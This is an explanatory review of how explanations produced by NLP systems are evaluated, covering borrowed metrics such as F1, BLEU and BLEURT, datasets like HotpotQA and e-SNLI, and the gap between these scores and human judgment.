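# How explanations are evaluated in NLP: borrowed automatic metrics and studies with people

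## Explanations in NLP and the metrics used to score them

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to read and write human language, for example to translate, answer questions or sort film reviews into positive and negative. Most of these systems are now large neural networks, and inspecting their calculations reveals little about why a given input led to a given output. Researchers therefore often have a system produce an explanation, which is whatever it gives with its output to show why it produced that output.

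The obvious judges of an explanation are the people who will read it, but studies with people are slow and expensive. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the predominant practice is to compare the system's explanation with a gold explanation, which a human annotator wrote or marked, and to give their similarity as a number. Such a number is a proxy score. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) uses "proxy" for an objective metric that represents, perhaps imperfectly, a more abstract quality. Most of the proxy scores in use come from other tasks, chiefly search and translation.

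### Three kinds of explanation

A rationale is the words or passages of the input that a model or a person marks as the reason for an output. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives the example of a hostile film review labelled "negative", where the rationale is the phrase "extraordinarily horrendous".

Supporting facts are whole sentences selected from a longer text as the evidence for an answer. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) presents questions that require a reader to combine two Wikipedia articles. One example concerns a musician in the band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out, and the reader must name the band he had belonged to earlier. The answer is Malfunkshun. The annotator marked five of the eight sentences in the two passages as supporting facts.

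A free-text explanation is written in ordinary sentences and can bring in knowledge that the input lacks. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations of how two sentences relate. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The annotator explained the contradiction by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

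Authors draw the boundaries between types of explanation slightly differently. Wiegreffe and Marasović, who reviewed 65 datasets, group supporting facts with rationales as "highlights" and keep a separate class for structured explanations, such as chains of facts.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of items that a system labels correctly. It suits tasks where each item gets one label, such as sorting reviews, but works poorly for selecting the relevant parts of a text, because most parts are usually irrelevant. If only two sentences in a forty-sentence text are relevant, a system that selects nothing is still right about the other 38, so its accuracy is 95%.

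Search engines face the same difficulty, since almost every document in a large collection is irrelevant to a given query. Search researchers therefore use two other measures. Precision is the share of the selected items that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct items that the system selected. The F-measure, which *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) traces to van Rijsbergen's work of 1979, combines them, and F1 is the version that gives both equal weight:

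F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system answers the Malfunkshun question and selects sentences 1, 2, 3 and 4. Three of its four choices match the gold explanation, so precision is 0.75. It found three of the five gold sentences, so recall is 0.6, and F1 is 0.67. *Extraction of Keyphrases from Text* shows that F1 never exceeds the average of precision and recall, and falls further below it the more they differ. In the forty-sentence text, a system that selects every sentence has perfect recall and a precision of 0.05, which gives an average of 0.53 and an F1 below 0.1.

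F1 treats every gold sentence as equally valuable. In the Malfunkshun example, sentence 7 contains the clue used in the question, that the singer died days before the release of "Apple". Sentence 4 covers where and when the band formed. A system that omits either sentence but gets the rest right has an F1 of 0.89, although a reader who wants to check the answer needs sentence 7 far more. For rationales, F1 can be computed over words instead of sentences.

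### BLEU

Free text needs a different kind of comparison, because two good explanations rarely use the same words. For this, the field borrowed from machine translation, where human evaluation could take weeks or months. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed a score that a computer could recalculate every day and called it an "understudy" to human judges.

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, the program counts how many n-grams of the candidate translation also occur in a human reference translation and divides by the number of n-grams in the candidate. This is precision again, except that a word in the candidate can match only as many times as it appears in a single reference. For a candidate consisting of "the" seven times and the reference "The cat is on the mat", this limit lowers the precision from 7/7 to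 2/7.

The four precisions, p₁ to p₄, are pooled over the whole test set and combined by a geometric mean, which suits numbers that shrink quickly as n grows. A brevity penalty (BP) then lowers the score of output that is too short, since the two-word candidate "of the" could otherwise get perfect precision. Recall would be the usual remedy, but Papineni and colleagues allowed several references per sentence, and a good translation uses only one of the wordings they offer. The full score is:

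BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the total length of the candidates and r is the total length of the references, counting for each sentence only the reference closest in length to the candidate. The score runs from 0 to 1, and even good human translations score well below 1. For example, the better of two human translators scored 0.26 against two references.

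Papineni and colleagues checked BLEU against human judgment. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated translations by three commercial systems and two humans, and BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the English speakers did. Papineni and colleagues also said that the score needs to agree with human judgment only on average over a test set. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but they expected such differences to average out over many sentences and several translators' styles.

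When BLEU is applied to a single explanation, chance overlaps in wording can change the score a lot. Deleting "not" from the gold explanation about the stick reverses its conclusion, but all ten remaining words still match, as do eight of nine pairs, seven of eight triples and six of seven runs of four. The brevity penalty is small, and BLEU is 0.82. A sound paraphrase, "nobody with a stick in one hand is empty-handed", shares no run of three words with the gold explanation and scores 0.

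### BLEURT and its relatives

Several other metrics compare a candidate with a reference, and Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, describe the main ones:

- ROUGE, a standard metric for summaries, measures how much of the reference's wording turns up in the candidate.
- METEOR matches single words but also accepts shared stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases.
- BERTScore, their own proposal, represents each word in its context as a vector, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text and computes an F1 from the similarities.

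"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" uses an example to motivate comparing texts by their word vectors. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both give "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars", which is closer in meaning to the reference.

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained a model to predict the rating a person would give. They started from BERT, a neural network that converts text into vectors, and added a layer that turns the vector for a reference and a candidate into one number. Human ratings are scarce, so they first made 6.5 million practice pairs from 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by dropping words, filling gaps by machine, or translating a passage into another language and back. The network learned to predict nine signals for each pair, including its BLEU score and whether one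 text implied the other. They then trained it on people's ratings of translations, minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual rating.

To test a metric like this, researchers compare how it ranks texts with how people rank them. They report a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's coefficient is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of raw scores. On translations from 2017, Sellam and colleagues report an average tau of 0.625 for BLEURT and 0.324 for BLEU. Leaving ties aside, this means BLEURT ordered about 81 pairs in 100 the way people did, and BLEU about 66.

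That is a clear improvement for scoring translations. The averages fell to 0.356 and 0.228 on the noisier 2018 ratings. Sellam and colleagues caution that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019. Moving from translations to explanations is a bigger change than four years of progress on one task, because the raters whose scores were used to train BLEURT were never asked whether a text explained anything.

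### What the borrowing assumes

BLEU is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. This is nearly true by definition, since a translator's job is to reproduce given content. Using BLEU to score explanations means assuming that an explanation serves users better the closer it is to the gold explanation. But an explanation has to help someone understand an output, and quite different explanations may do that equally well. In *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) object to BLEU because an explanation can differ in content from the gold one and still be a good explanation of the same output.

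The gold explanation can also be less complete than the system's. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that researchers usually ask annotators for enough evidence to justify the label, and seldom for all of it. The film reviewer also refuses to "waste any more words on it". If the gold rationale is only "extraordinarily horrendous", a system that marks both phrases has found more of the evidence, but its precision is 2/8 and its F1 is 0.4.

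Schlegel and colleagues see no guarantee that these scores match human intuition, but they still recommend overlap with human rationales as a short-term way to build benchmarks, because a study with people has to be paid for again with every new system. The scores have also remained in use since large language models arrived. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) uses BLEU and BLEURT, alongside language models as evaluators, to assess generated text in general.

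### Plausibility and faithfulness

Each of the comparisons above needs only two texts, or two sets of words or sentences, and does not use the model being explained. This matters because people want at least two things from an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

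Schuff and colleagues use a thought experiment to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Suppose a classifier calls a film review negative because of the words "extraordinarily horrendous" and highlights those words. Now replace it with a classifier that calls every short review negative, but keep the highlighting. The explanation is as plausible as before, because the reader sees the same thing, but it is no longer faithful. Its F1 against the gold rationale is also unchanged, so F1 cannot measure faithfulness, and neither can BLEU or BLEURT. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) accordingly treats agreement with human rationales as evidence of plausibility only.

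Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. They add that asking people to rate explanations does not help evaluate faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

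An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness for free-text explanations by large language models.

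### Three levels of evaluation

We learn more about users when an evaluation involves them more directly. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. For a system meant to help doctors with diagnosis, researchers have doctors make diagnoses with it and check whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations by other humans would have helped. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that such studies are rare in NLP.

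Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. How well they predict it is called the explanation's simulatability. Researchers can also ask them what would have to change in the input to produce a different output.

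Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy instead of people, such as F1, BLEU or BLEURT computed against a gold explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept it when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical, but they consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model or measure. BLEU had such support from the start, because it was tested against twenty people's ratings of translations. Those ratings cannot show whether BLEU also tracks the quality of explanations. Testing that requires people who read explanations.

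## HotpotQA: scoring supporting facts with F1

Yang and colleagues published HotpotQA, the source of the Malfunkshun question, in 2018. The question-answering datasets they compared it with supplied only answers and did not mark which parts of a text led to them. HotpotQA also supplies the supporting facts for every question. Yang and colleagues wanted these facts as extra training material and as a standard for testing how well a system explains its answers.

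### Building the dataset

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues found that crowd workers could rarely write a sensible two-article question about an arbitrary set of paragraphs. They therefore used the opening paragraphs of two articles as a candidate pair when the first paragraph linked to the second article. To answer "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", for example, a reader has to learn from one article that the singer is Thom Yorke and find his birthday in another. For about a quarter of the questions, workers instead compared two similar things, for example by asking about the number of NBA teams that Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant had played for.

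The workers, hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, read both paragraphs, wrote a question and its answer, and marked the sentences that determine the answer. This produced 112,779 usable examples. Yang and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and judged that 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs and 2% had no answer in the text.

The benchmark has two settings, and in both a system must answer the question and select the supporting facts. In the "distractor" setting, the system receives the worker's two paragraphs and eight others that a search program picked for their similarity to the question. In the harder "full wiki" setting, it must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

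### From answers to explanations

Most answers in HotpotQA are short phrases copied from the text, as in SQuAD, an earlier benchmark with questions about single paragraphs. Yang and colleagues reused SQuAD's two metrics. Exact match is 1 if the system's answer is identical to the gold answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

They then applied the same two metrics to the supporting facts, comparing sentences instead of words, "to assess the explainability of the models". They argued briefly that, because workers had marked the supporting facts, they could test a model's explainability by comparing the sentences it selected with those the workers had marked.

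A third score, joint F1, combines answer and explanation:

joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision

joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

The scoring program calculates joint F1 for each question and averages the results. A system that does badly on either task gets a low joint score. If the answer is completely right, its precision and recall are both 1, so joint F1 equals supporting-fact F1.

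Suppose a question has two gold facts and its ten paragraphs contain 40 sentences. A system that answers correctly but selects one gold fact and one irrelevant sentence has precision and recall of 0.5, so both F1 scores are 0.5. Selecting all 40 sentences lowers both scores to about 0.1. The table shows three other cases.

| Answer | Sentences selected | Precision | Recall | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
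|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | One gold, one irrelevant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right | All 40 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right | One gold | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Right | Both gold, two irrelevant | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Wrong | Both gold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The low score for selecting everything is reasonable, because the reader still has to find the evidence. The two scores of 0.67 are harder to defend. A reader given both gold facts and two irrelevant sentences can check the answer by reading four sentences, but a reader given only one gold fact cannot check it, because the question needs both.

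Wrong answers cause another problem, because the gold facts are evidence for the gold answer. If a system selects the sentence that led to its wrong answer, a reader might spot the mistake from that sentence, but F1 counts the selection as an error.

### The first results

For their baseline, Yang and colleagues took an existing question-answering network and added a component that estimates how likely each sentence is to be a supporting fact. They took the baseline's supporting-fact and joint F1 scores as a sign that explainability could still improve.

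To get figures for people, they had at least three more workers answer 1,000 of the questions and mark the supporting facts. They then scored the original worker as if that worker were a system, each time using whichever new worker's response matched best. Yang and colleagues report these results, in percent:

| | Answer exact match | Answer F1 | Facts exact match | Facts F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
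| Baseline, distractor test set | 45.5 | 59.0 | 22.2 | 66.6 | 41.4 |
| Baseline given only the two right paragraphs, 1,000 questions | 65.9 | 74.7 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 68.2 |
| Crowd workers, 1,000 questions | 83.6 | 91.4 | 61.5 | 90.0 | 82.6 |

Yang and colleagues note that workers agreed less on supporting facts than on answers, perhaps because choosing supporting facts is more subjective. The difference is small in F1 but large in exact match. For 38.5% of the questions, none of the new workers marked exactly the same sentences as the original worker. A system's selection can therefore differ from the gold explanation and still match one that another careful person would make.

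When given only the two right paragraphs, the 2018 baseline matched the workers at selecting sentences but was far behind them at answering. Supporting-fact F1 in the distractor setting therefore depends heavily on finding the right paragraphs among ten.

Later systems closed most of the remaining gap. *Select, Answer and Explain* (Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports a supporting-fact F1 of 86.9 and a joint F1 of 71.5 on the distractor test set. A results table on Wizwand's *Multi-hop Question Answering on HotpotQA blind (test)* lists a 2023 system, Beam Retrieval, at 90.1 for supporting facts. That is about the same as the workers' 90.0, although the workers' test was easier because they had several references to match instead of one.

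Yang and colleagues call the use of BLEU and ROUGE in MS MARCO, a dataset of questions that people typed into a search engine, questionable because other researchers had found that these metrics correlate poorly with human judgment. They don't report checking whether supporting-fact F1 correlates with human judgment. Their study with workers measured how often people mark the same sentences, but nobody rated a system's explanation or used one to decide whether an answer was right.

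### What supporting-fact F1 can and cannot show

Supporting-fact F1 is a sound measure of evidence retrieval, meaning how well a system finds the sentences a person considered necessary. *Revealing the Importance of Semantic Retrieval for Machine Reading at Scale* (2019) uses the same calculation on the same dataset and calls it an evaluation of "sentence-level retrieval".

A high supporting-fact F1 is weak evidence about how a system reached its answer. Tu and colleagues built a system that first picks two documents. One component then predicts the answer from their full text, and another predicts the supporting sentences. The answer component does not receive the selected sentences as input. Instead, the sentence component uses the scores that the answer component gives to possible answers. Tu and colleagues call the system interpretable, but a high F1 would not show that the system based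 its answer on the sentences it shows the user.

A system can get a high F1 without connecting the facts. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question asking which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model could pick the only sentence that mentions the Cold War and, separately, the only sentence that dates a country's independence. It would answer "India" and select both gold facts without comparing the dates.

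To find out how far this shortcut goes, Trivedi and colleagues made two copies of each question's context, then removed one of the two gold paragraphs from the first copy and the other from the second. They trained XLNet, a large language model of the time, on these incomplete contexts and pooled the sentences it selected from the two copies. XLNet reached a supporting-fact F1 of 75.7, higher than the original baseline, although its input never contained both gold paragraphs. They also tested an XLNet trained in the usual way and estimated that only 17.5 of its 71.9 points of answer F1 came from connecting facts. They caution that their test is unfair to a model that has already learned one of the facts and does connect it with the other.

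The gold labels are less reliable than they first seemed. Based on a small sample, Yang and colleagues had judged the marked facts to be of high quality. But Trivedi and colleagues found the sentence labels too noisy for building a harder version of the dataset and used the paragraph labels instead.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), a successor to HotpotQA, keeps supporting-fact F1 for the sentences a system selects and adds a score for evidence the system generates itself. On 100 questions, the baseline model scored 69.9 for selecting sentences but only 16.7 for generating evidence, while graduate students averaged 92.6 and 75.6. The students lost some points for using a different name for something than the gold evidence did, so the evidence score also penalises legitimate variation.

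None of these scores involves a reader, so they don't measure whether the selected facts help anyone decide when to trust an answer. Researchers later studied that question with users of the leaderboard systems.

Researchers still use supporting-fact F1, on newer systems than those it was designed for. *Bactrainus* (2025) applies the official formulas to large language models. *Compiled Memory* (2026), which describes a method for improving a language model's instructions from past experience, uses joint F1 as its main measure for GPT-4o on HotpotQA, although it writes the score as a simple product of the two F1s. An early version of the method, which learned only from how answers were derived, raised answer F1 but lowered supporting-fact F1, so getting better at answering apparently does not make a model better at selecting the gold evidence. The remedy was to tell the model that a better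 answer with worse fact selection is "NOT a net win". *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trains AI research agents on automatically generated tasks, and the code for one of these tasks scores HotpotQA's supporting facts by F1.

### Fact checking and science questions

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a similar score for fact checking in the same year. It contains 185,445 claims, which a system must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For supported and refuted claims, annotators marked Wikipedia sentences as evidence, and F1 compares the sentences the system selects with theirs.

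Thorne and colleagues also measured how complete the gold evidence was. For 1% of the data, expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia with no time limit. The regular annotators had marked only 72% of the evidence the experts found. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film credits. A system that selects one of those credits loses precision for a correct choice. Thorne and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend having people check such apparent errors.

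The competition they ran on this data used a different main score, which gave a point for a correct label only if the system also returned at least one complete set of evidence. A system could return up to five sentences, with no penalty for superfluous ones. The results, in Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, show how much the choice of metric matters. The team with the best evidence F1, 64.9, came fourth. The second-place team had an evidence F1 of only 35.0, because 78% of the sentences it returned did not match the gold evidence. Which team's evidence would be more useful to a fact checker depends on how harmful a missing sentence is compared with an irrelevant one, which neither score measures.

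Jansen and Ustalov (2019), in *TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration*, scored explanations for school science questions with mean average precision, a metric borrowed from the evaluation of ranked search results. Given a question and its correct answer, a system ranks about 4,950 short facts and should put those in the gold explanation first. For each gold fact, the metric takes the share of facts in the ranking, up to and including that fact, that are gold. The average of these shares is the question's average precision, and the mean over all questions is the mean average precision.

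For a question about which process turned an ice cube in the sun to water, a simple baseline placed the first three of the eleven gold facts at ranks 1, 7 and 18, so the precision at those ranks was 1/1, 2/7 and 3/18. The other eight ranked much lower, and the average precision was 0.149. The fact at rank 4, that melting is when solids are heated above their melting point, received no credit because the gold explanation describes melting in other words.

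Such cases turned out to be common. For *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) had science teachers rate the facts most likely to be relevant to each question. The teachers found about 80,600 relevant facts outside the gold explanations, roughly four times as many as those explanations contained.

Jansen and colleagues then checked the explanations of three systems by hand on 50 questions. The best system's explanations included all the important gold facts for 36% of the questions, but human judges found them complete for 72%. The other two systems scored 10% and 21% on the comparison with gold facts, but the judges rated both at 44%. The judges were one of the researchers and a science teacher, who assessed whether the reasoning had gaps, not whether a pupil would understand it.

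The organisers of the 2021 TextGraphs task switched to the teachers' ratings. Systems now had to rank facts by their relevance to the question, whether or not the gold explanation included them (Kalyan and Witteveen, 2021, *Textgraphs-15 Shared Task System Description*).

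## e-SNLI: scoring written explanations with BLEU

By the time e-SNLI appeared in 2018, researchers had already scored written explanations with metrics from image captioning and machine translation.

### Captions and worked solutions

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a system to justify the output of a bird classifier. It might write that an image shows a western grebe because the bird has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. They scored these sentences with METEOR and with CIDEr, a captioning metric that counts shared n-grams and gives more weight to rare ones. The reference sentences came from an existing set of image descriptions. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge that the writers of those descriptions were describing birds rather than explaining why a bird belonged to its species.

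Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the sentences from five versions of the system for 91 images. The full version came first on every measure, but the metrics and the experts disagreed on the order of the other four. The version with the second-best METEOR and CIDEr scores got the worst average rank from the experts, 3.22 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their second choice, at 2.92, was a version that never received the image and produced the same sentence for every bird of a species. All five averages were close to 3, the average that random ranking would give, so the experts' preferences were weak.

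Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with worked solutions and used BLEU to compare a system's solution with the gold one. They report BLEU multiplied by 100, as most later papers do. A standard neural network scored 8.6. Letting it copy words and numbers from the question raised its BLEU to 21.3, but it chose the right one of five answers only 20.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Their model, which carries out the arithmetic while it writes, scored 27.2 and got 36.4% right. Unlike most explanations, these solutions lead to an answer that can be checked, so readers could see that a system can reach a BLEU of 21 without solving the problems.

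### Collecting the explanations

e-SNLI adds explanations to SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs for a task called natural language inference. Each pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis. A system must label the pair as entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. In one entailment pair, the premise describes a man in an orange vest who leans over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck.

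Camburu and colleagues gave crowd workers the two sentences and the correct label, and asked why the label applied. The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential and then wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. The explanation was supposed to make sense on its own, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women". For entailment pairs, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that did not appear in the premise, while one good reason was enough for the other two labels. In total, 6,325 workers wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

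Some workers filled in templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which repeat the pair without giving a reason. Camburu and colleagues searched for such templates and had the matching explanations, 11% of the total, rewritten. They also graded 1,000 random explanations by hand, giving partial credit to those with only some of the required reasons. The error rate was 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment pairs, where workers often stopped after one reason. A system that reproduced one of these faulty explanations word for word would get a perfect BLEU score.

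### BLEU against grading by hand

Camburu and colleagues trained three systems. The first predicts a label and then generates an explanation for it. The second generates the explanation first, and a separate network predicts the label from the explanation alone. The third works like the second but adds attention, which lets the network draw on individual words of the two input sentences as it generates the explanation.

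The e-SNLI paper calculated BLEU against two of the three gold explanations for each test pair. To measure how closely people's explanations match one another, it scored the third gold explanation against the same two. It also graded each system's explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, counting only pairs where the system's label was right.

| | BLEU | Correct explanations | Correct labels |
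|---|---|---|---|
| Label first | 22.40 | 34.68% | 83.96% |
| Explanation first | 24.14 | 49.8% | 81.59% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% | 81.71% |
| Human annotators | 22.51 | about 90% (separate sample) | – |

The first system's BLEU score was almost the same as the annotators', although only about a third of its explanations were correct. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on their own grading from then on.

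The third system, an even clearer case, beat the annotators by five BLEU points, although more than a third of its explanations were wrong, compared with about a tenth of theirs. The system probably scored higher because it had learned the most common wordings from half a million explanations, while each annotator had their own habits. Wording also depends heavily on the label. A network given only the explanation predicted the label with 96.83% accuracy. A system can therefore match many n-grams by using the typical phrasing for a label, whatever reason it gives.

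BLEU ranked the three systems in the right order, which gives some support for using it as Papineni and colleagues intended, to compare the average scores of similar systems over a whole test set. But a random ranking of three systems would be right one time in six, and the hand-graded samples were small. The first system's 34.68% comes from 80 explanations and could be off by about ten points either way. The size of a BLEU difference was also a poor guide to the difference in correctness. The first and second systems differed by 1.7 points of BLEU and 15 points of correctness, while the second and third differed by 3.4 points of BLEU and 14 points of correctness. Ranking the systems correctly also doesn't support using BLEU to compare systems with people, since it scored all but the first system above the annotators.

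Grading by hand also revealed a weakness that label accuracy did not. Some words in SNLI's hypotheses hint at the label; "sleeping", for instance, appears mostly in contradictions. When a system was given only the hypothesis, it labelled 66 of the 100 pairs correctly, but only about 7 of its explanations were correct.

### Scoring a single explanation

The gold explanation for the man leaning over the truck is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it". The table compares it with three invented explanations and gives BLEU on its original scale from 0 to 1.

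| Explanation | Quality | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is not touching it | Wrong | 0.79 |
| A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck implies a man is touching a truck | Template without a reason | 0.31 |
| His body rests against the vehicle when he leans on it | Sound | 0 |

The first and last rows show the same weakness as the stick example. Adding "not" reverses the meaning, but 12 of 13 words still match, as do 10 of 12 pairs, 8 of 11 triples and 7 of 10 runs of four. The correct paraphrase shares no two consecutive words with the gold explanation. Some programs replace zero counts with small values, which would raise the paraphrase's score to just under 0.05.

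The template is the kind of answer that Camburu and colleagues sent back to be rewritten, but it scores above the average of every system they tested. A score for one sentence is not strictly comparable with an average over a test set. The template scores well because the gold explanation is nearly a template itself. The gold explanation asserts that leaning over a truck implies touching it and does not explain why.

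Small but decisive errors also occur in practice. One system wrote that three firemen "are putting out of a subway station" and that this need not mean they are putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues graded this explanation 0, though they noted that it was only one word out of twenty away from being correct. Averaging scores over a test set evens out differences in style, but it cannot correct for one system making more of these errors than another.

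### BLEU after e-SNLI

Researchers kept using BLEU for explanations. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) even credited Camburu and colleagues with proposing it for e-SNLI. They also used it for CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for commonsense questions, while warning that many of the dataset's gold explanations are nonsensical. For a question about what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer" and the gold explanation is "health complications". Because BLEU measures quality only loosely, Narang and colleagues also had crowd workers judge 100 explanations per dataset. Five workers judged whether each explanation supported the system's answer, and the majority vote counted.

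Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, found that BLEU was the most common measure in earlier work on written explanations. They pointed out that when a model predicts the wrong label, BLEU rewards an argument for the correct label over the model's actual reason for its prediction. BLEU is therefore least suitable for scoring explanations of errors, which may be the ones users need most. Supporting-fact F1 has a similar problem with wrong answers.

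Other researchers dropped BLEU and relied on people. In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) had five annotators judge explanations for the first 100 SNLI test pairs. They also rebuilt the attention system from e-SNLI on a newer language model. On average, the annotators judged 92.47% of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs to be correct, but only 76.62% were accepted by every annotator. Camburu and colleagues had reported 64.27% for the original system. The newer language model probably accounts for part of the improvement, but the difference between 92% and 77% comes entirely from how the votes were counted. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same 100 pairs.

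In *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, Abzianidze (2023) criticises the resulting practice of checking explanations by hand. Papers on e-SNLI typically check 50 to 100 explanations, which takes time, represents the dataset poorly and is hard to replicate. He attributes BLEU's failure to the fact that explanations can vary more freely than translations. In the e-SNLI development set, the longest of the three gold explanations for a pair averages about 18 words and the shortest about 9. He proposes replacing free text with structured proofs, which a program can check.

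A 2020 competition tested BLEU on many more systems than e-SNLI had. In *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) asked teams to build systems that explain why a statement such as "John put an elephant into the fridge" makes no sense. The official score was BLEU against three gold explanations. For 100 statements, three crowd workers also rated each system's explanation from 0 to 3.

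The system with the highest BLEU score, 22.4, tied for fourth in the human ratings, and the system people rated highest came eighth on BLEU. A program that repeated the nonsensical statement, explaining nothing, would have scored 17.2 and come fourth out of 18 on BLEU. *BUT-FIT at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Jon, Fajcik and colleagues, 2020), which describes the system with the highest BLEU score, reports that BLEU correlated poorly with human evaluation. *ANA at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Konar, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which describes the system people rated highest, gives an example of that system's output, "Book is not a timekeeping device", which was a good explanation but had little overlap with its reference.

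In the published results, the Spearman correlation between BLEU and the human ratings is about 0.80 across all 17 systems, because people also rated the systems with very low BLEU poorly. Among the eight systems with the highest BLEU, the correlation is −0.08. BLEU could separate systems that failed at the task from those that did reasonably well, but it was useless for choosing among the better ones, which is what a leaderboard is for. The three e-SNLI systems, with between 35% and 64% of their explanations correct, differed enough for BLEU to order them.

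Some researchers moved on to learned metrics such as BLEURT. Researchers still commonly supplement automatic scores with small human checks. For example, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a paper on explanations for fact checking, 12 participants ranked 120 explanations of 40 claims by helpfulness, coverage and three other criteria.

### How good are the gold explanations?

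A better way of comparing texts would not help if the gold explanation were a poor standard. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) argues that NLP researchers use the word "explanation" for three different things. A proximal mechanism shows how the label follows from the text. Evidence only points to the relevant words or sentences. A procedure is a rule to apply, such as looking for "and his wife" between two names to find married couples.

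e-SNLI was meant to collect mechanisms, but Tan gives examples that contain none. For a pair about men at a gay pride festival, the gold explanation is "The men are attending the festival", which just repeats the hypothesis. Another concerns bikers on a stone road with spectators watching. The annotator wrote that this implies a bike competition, which is neither true nor relevant to the hypothesis that the bikers are on a stone road.

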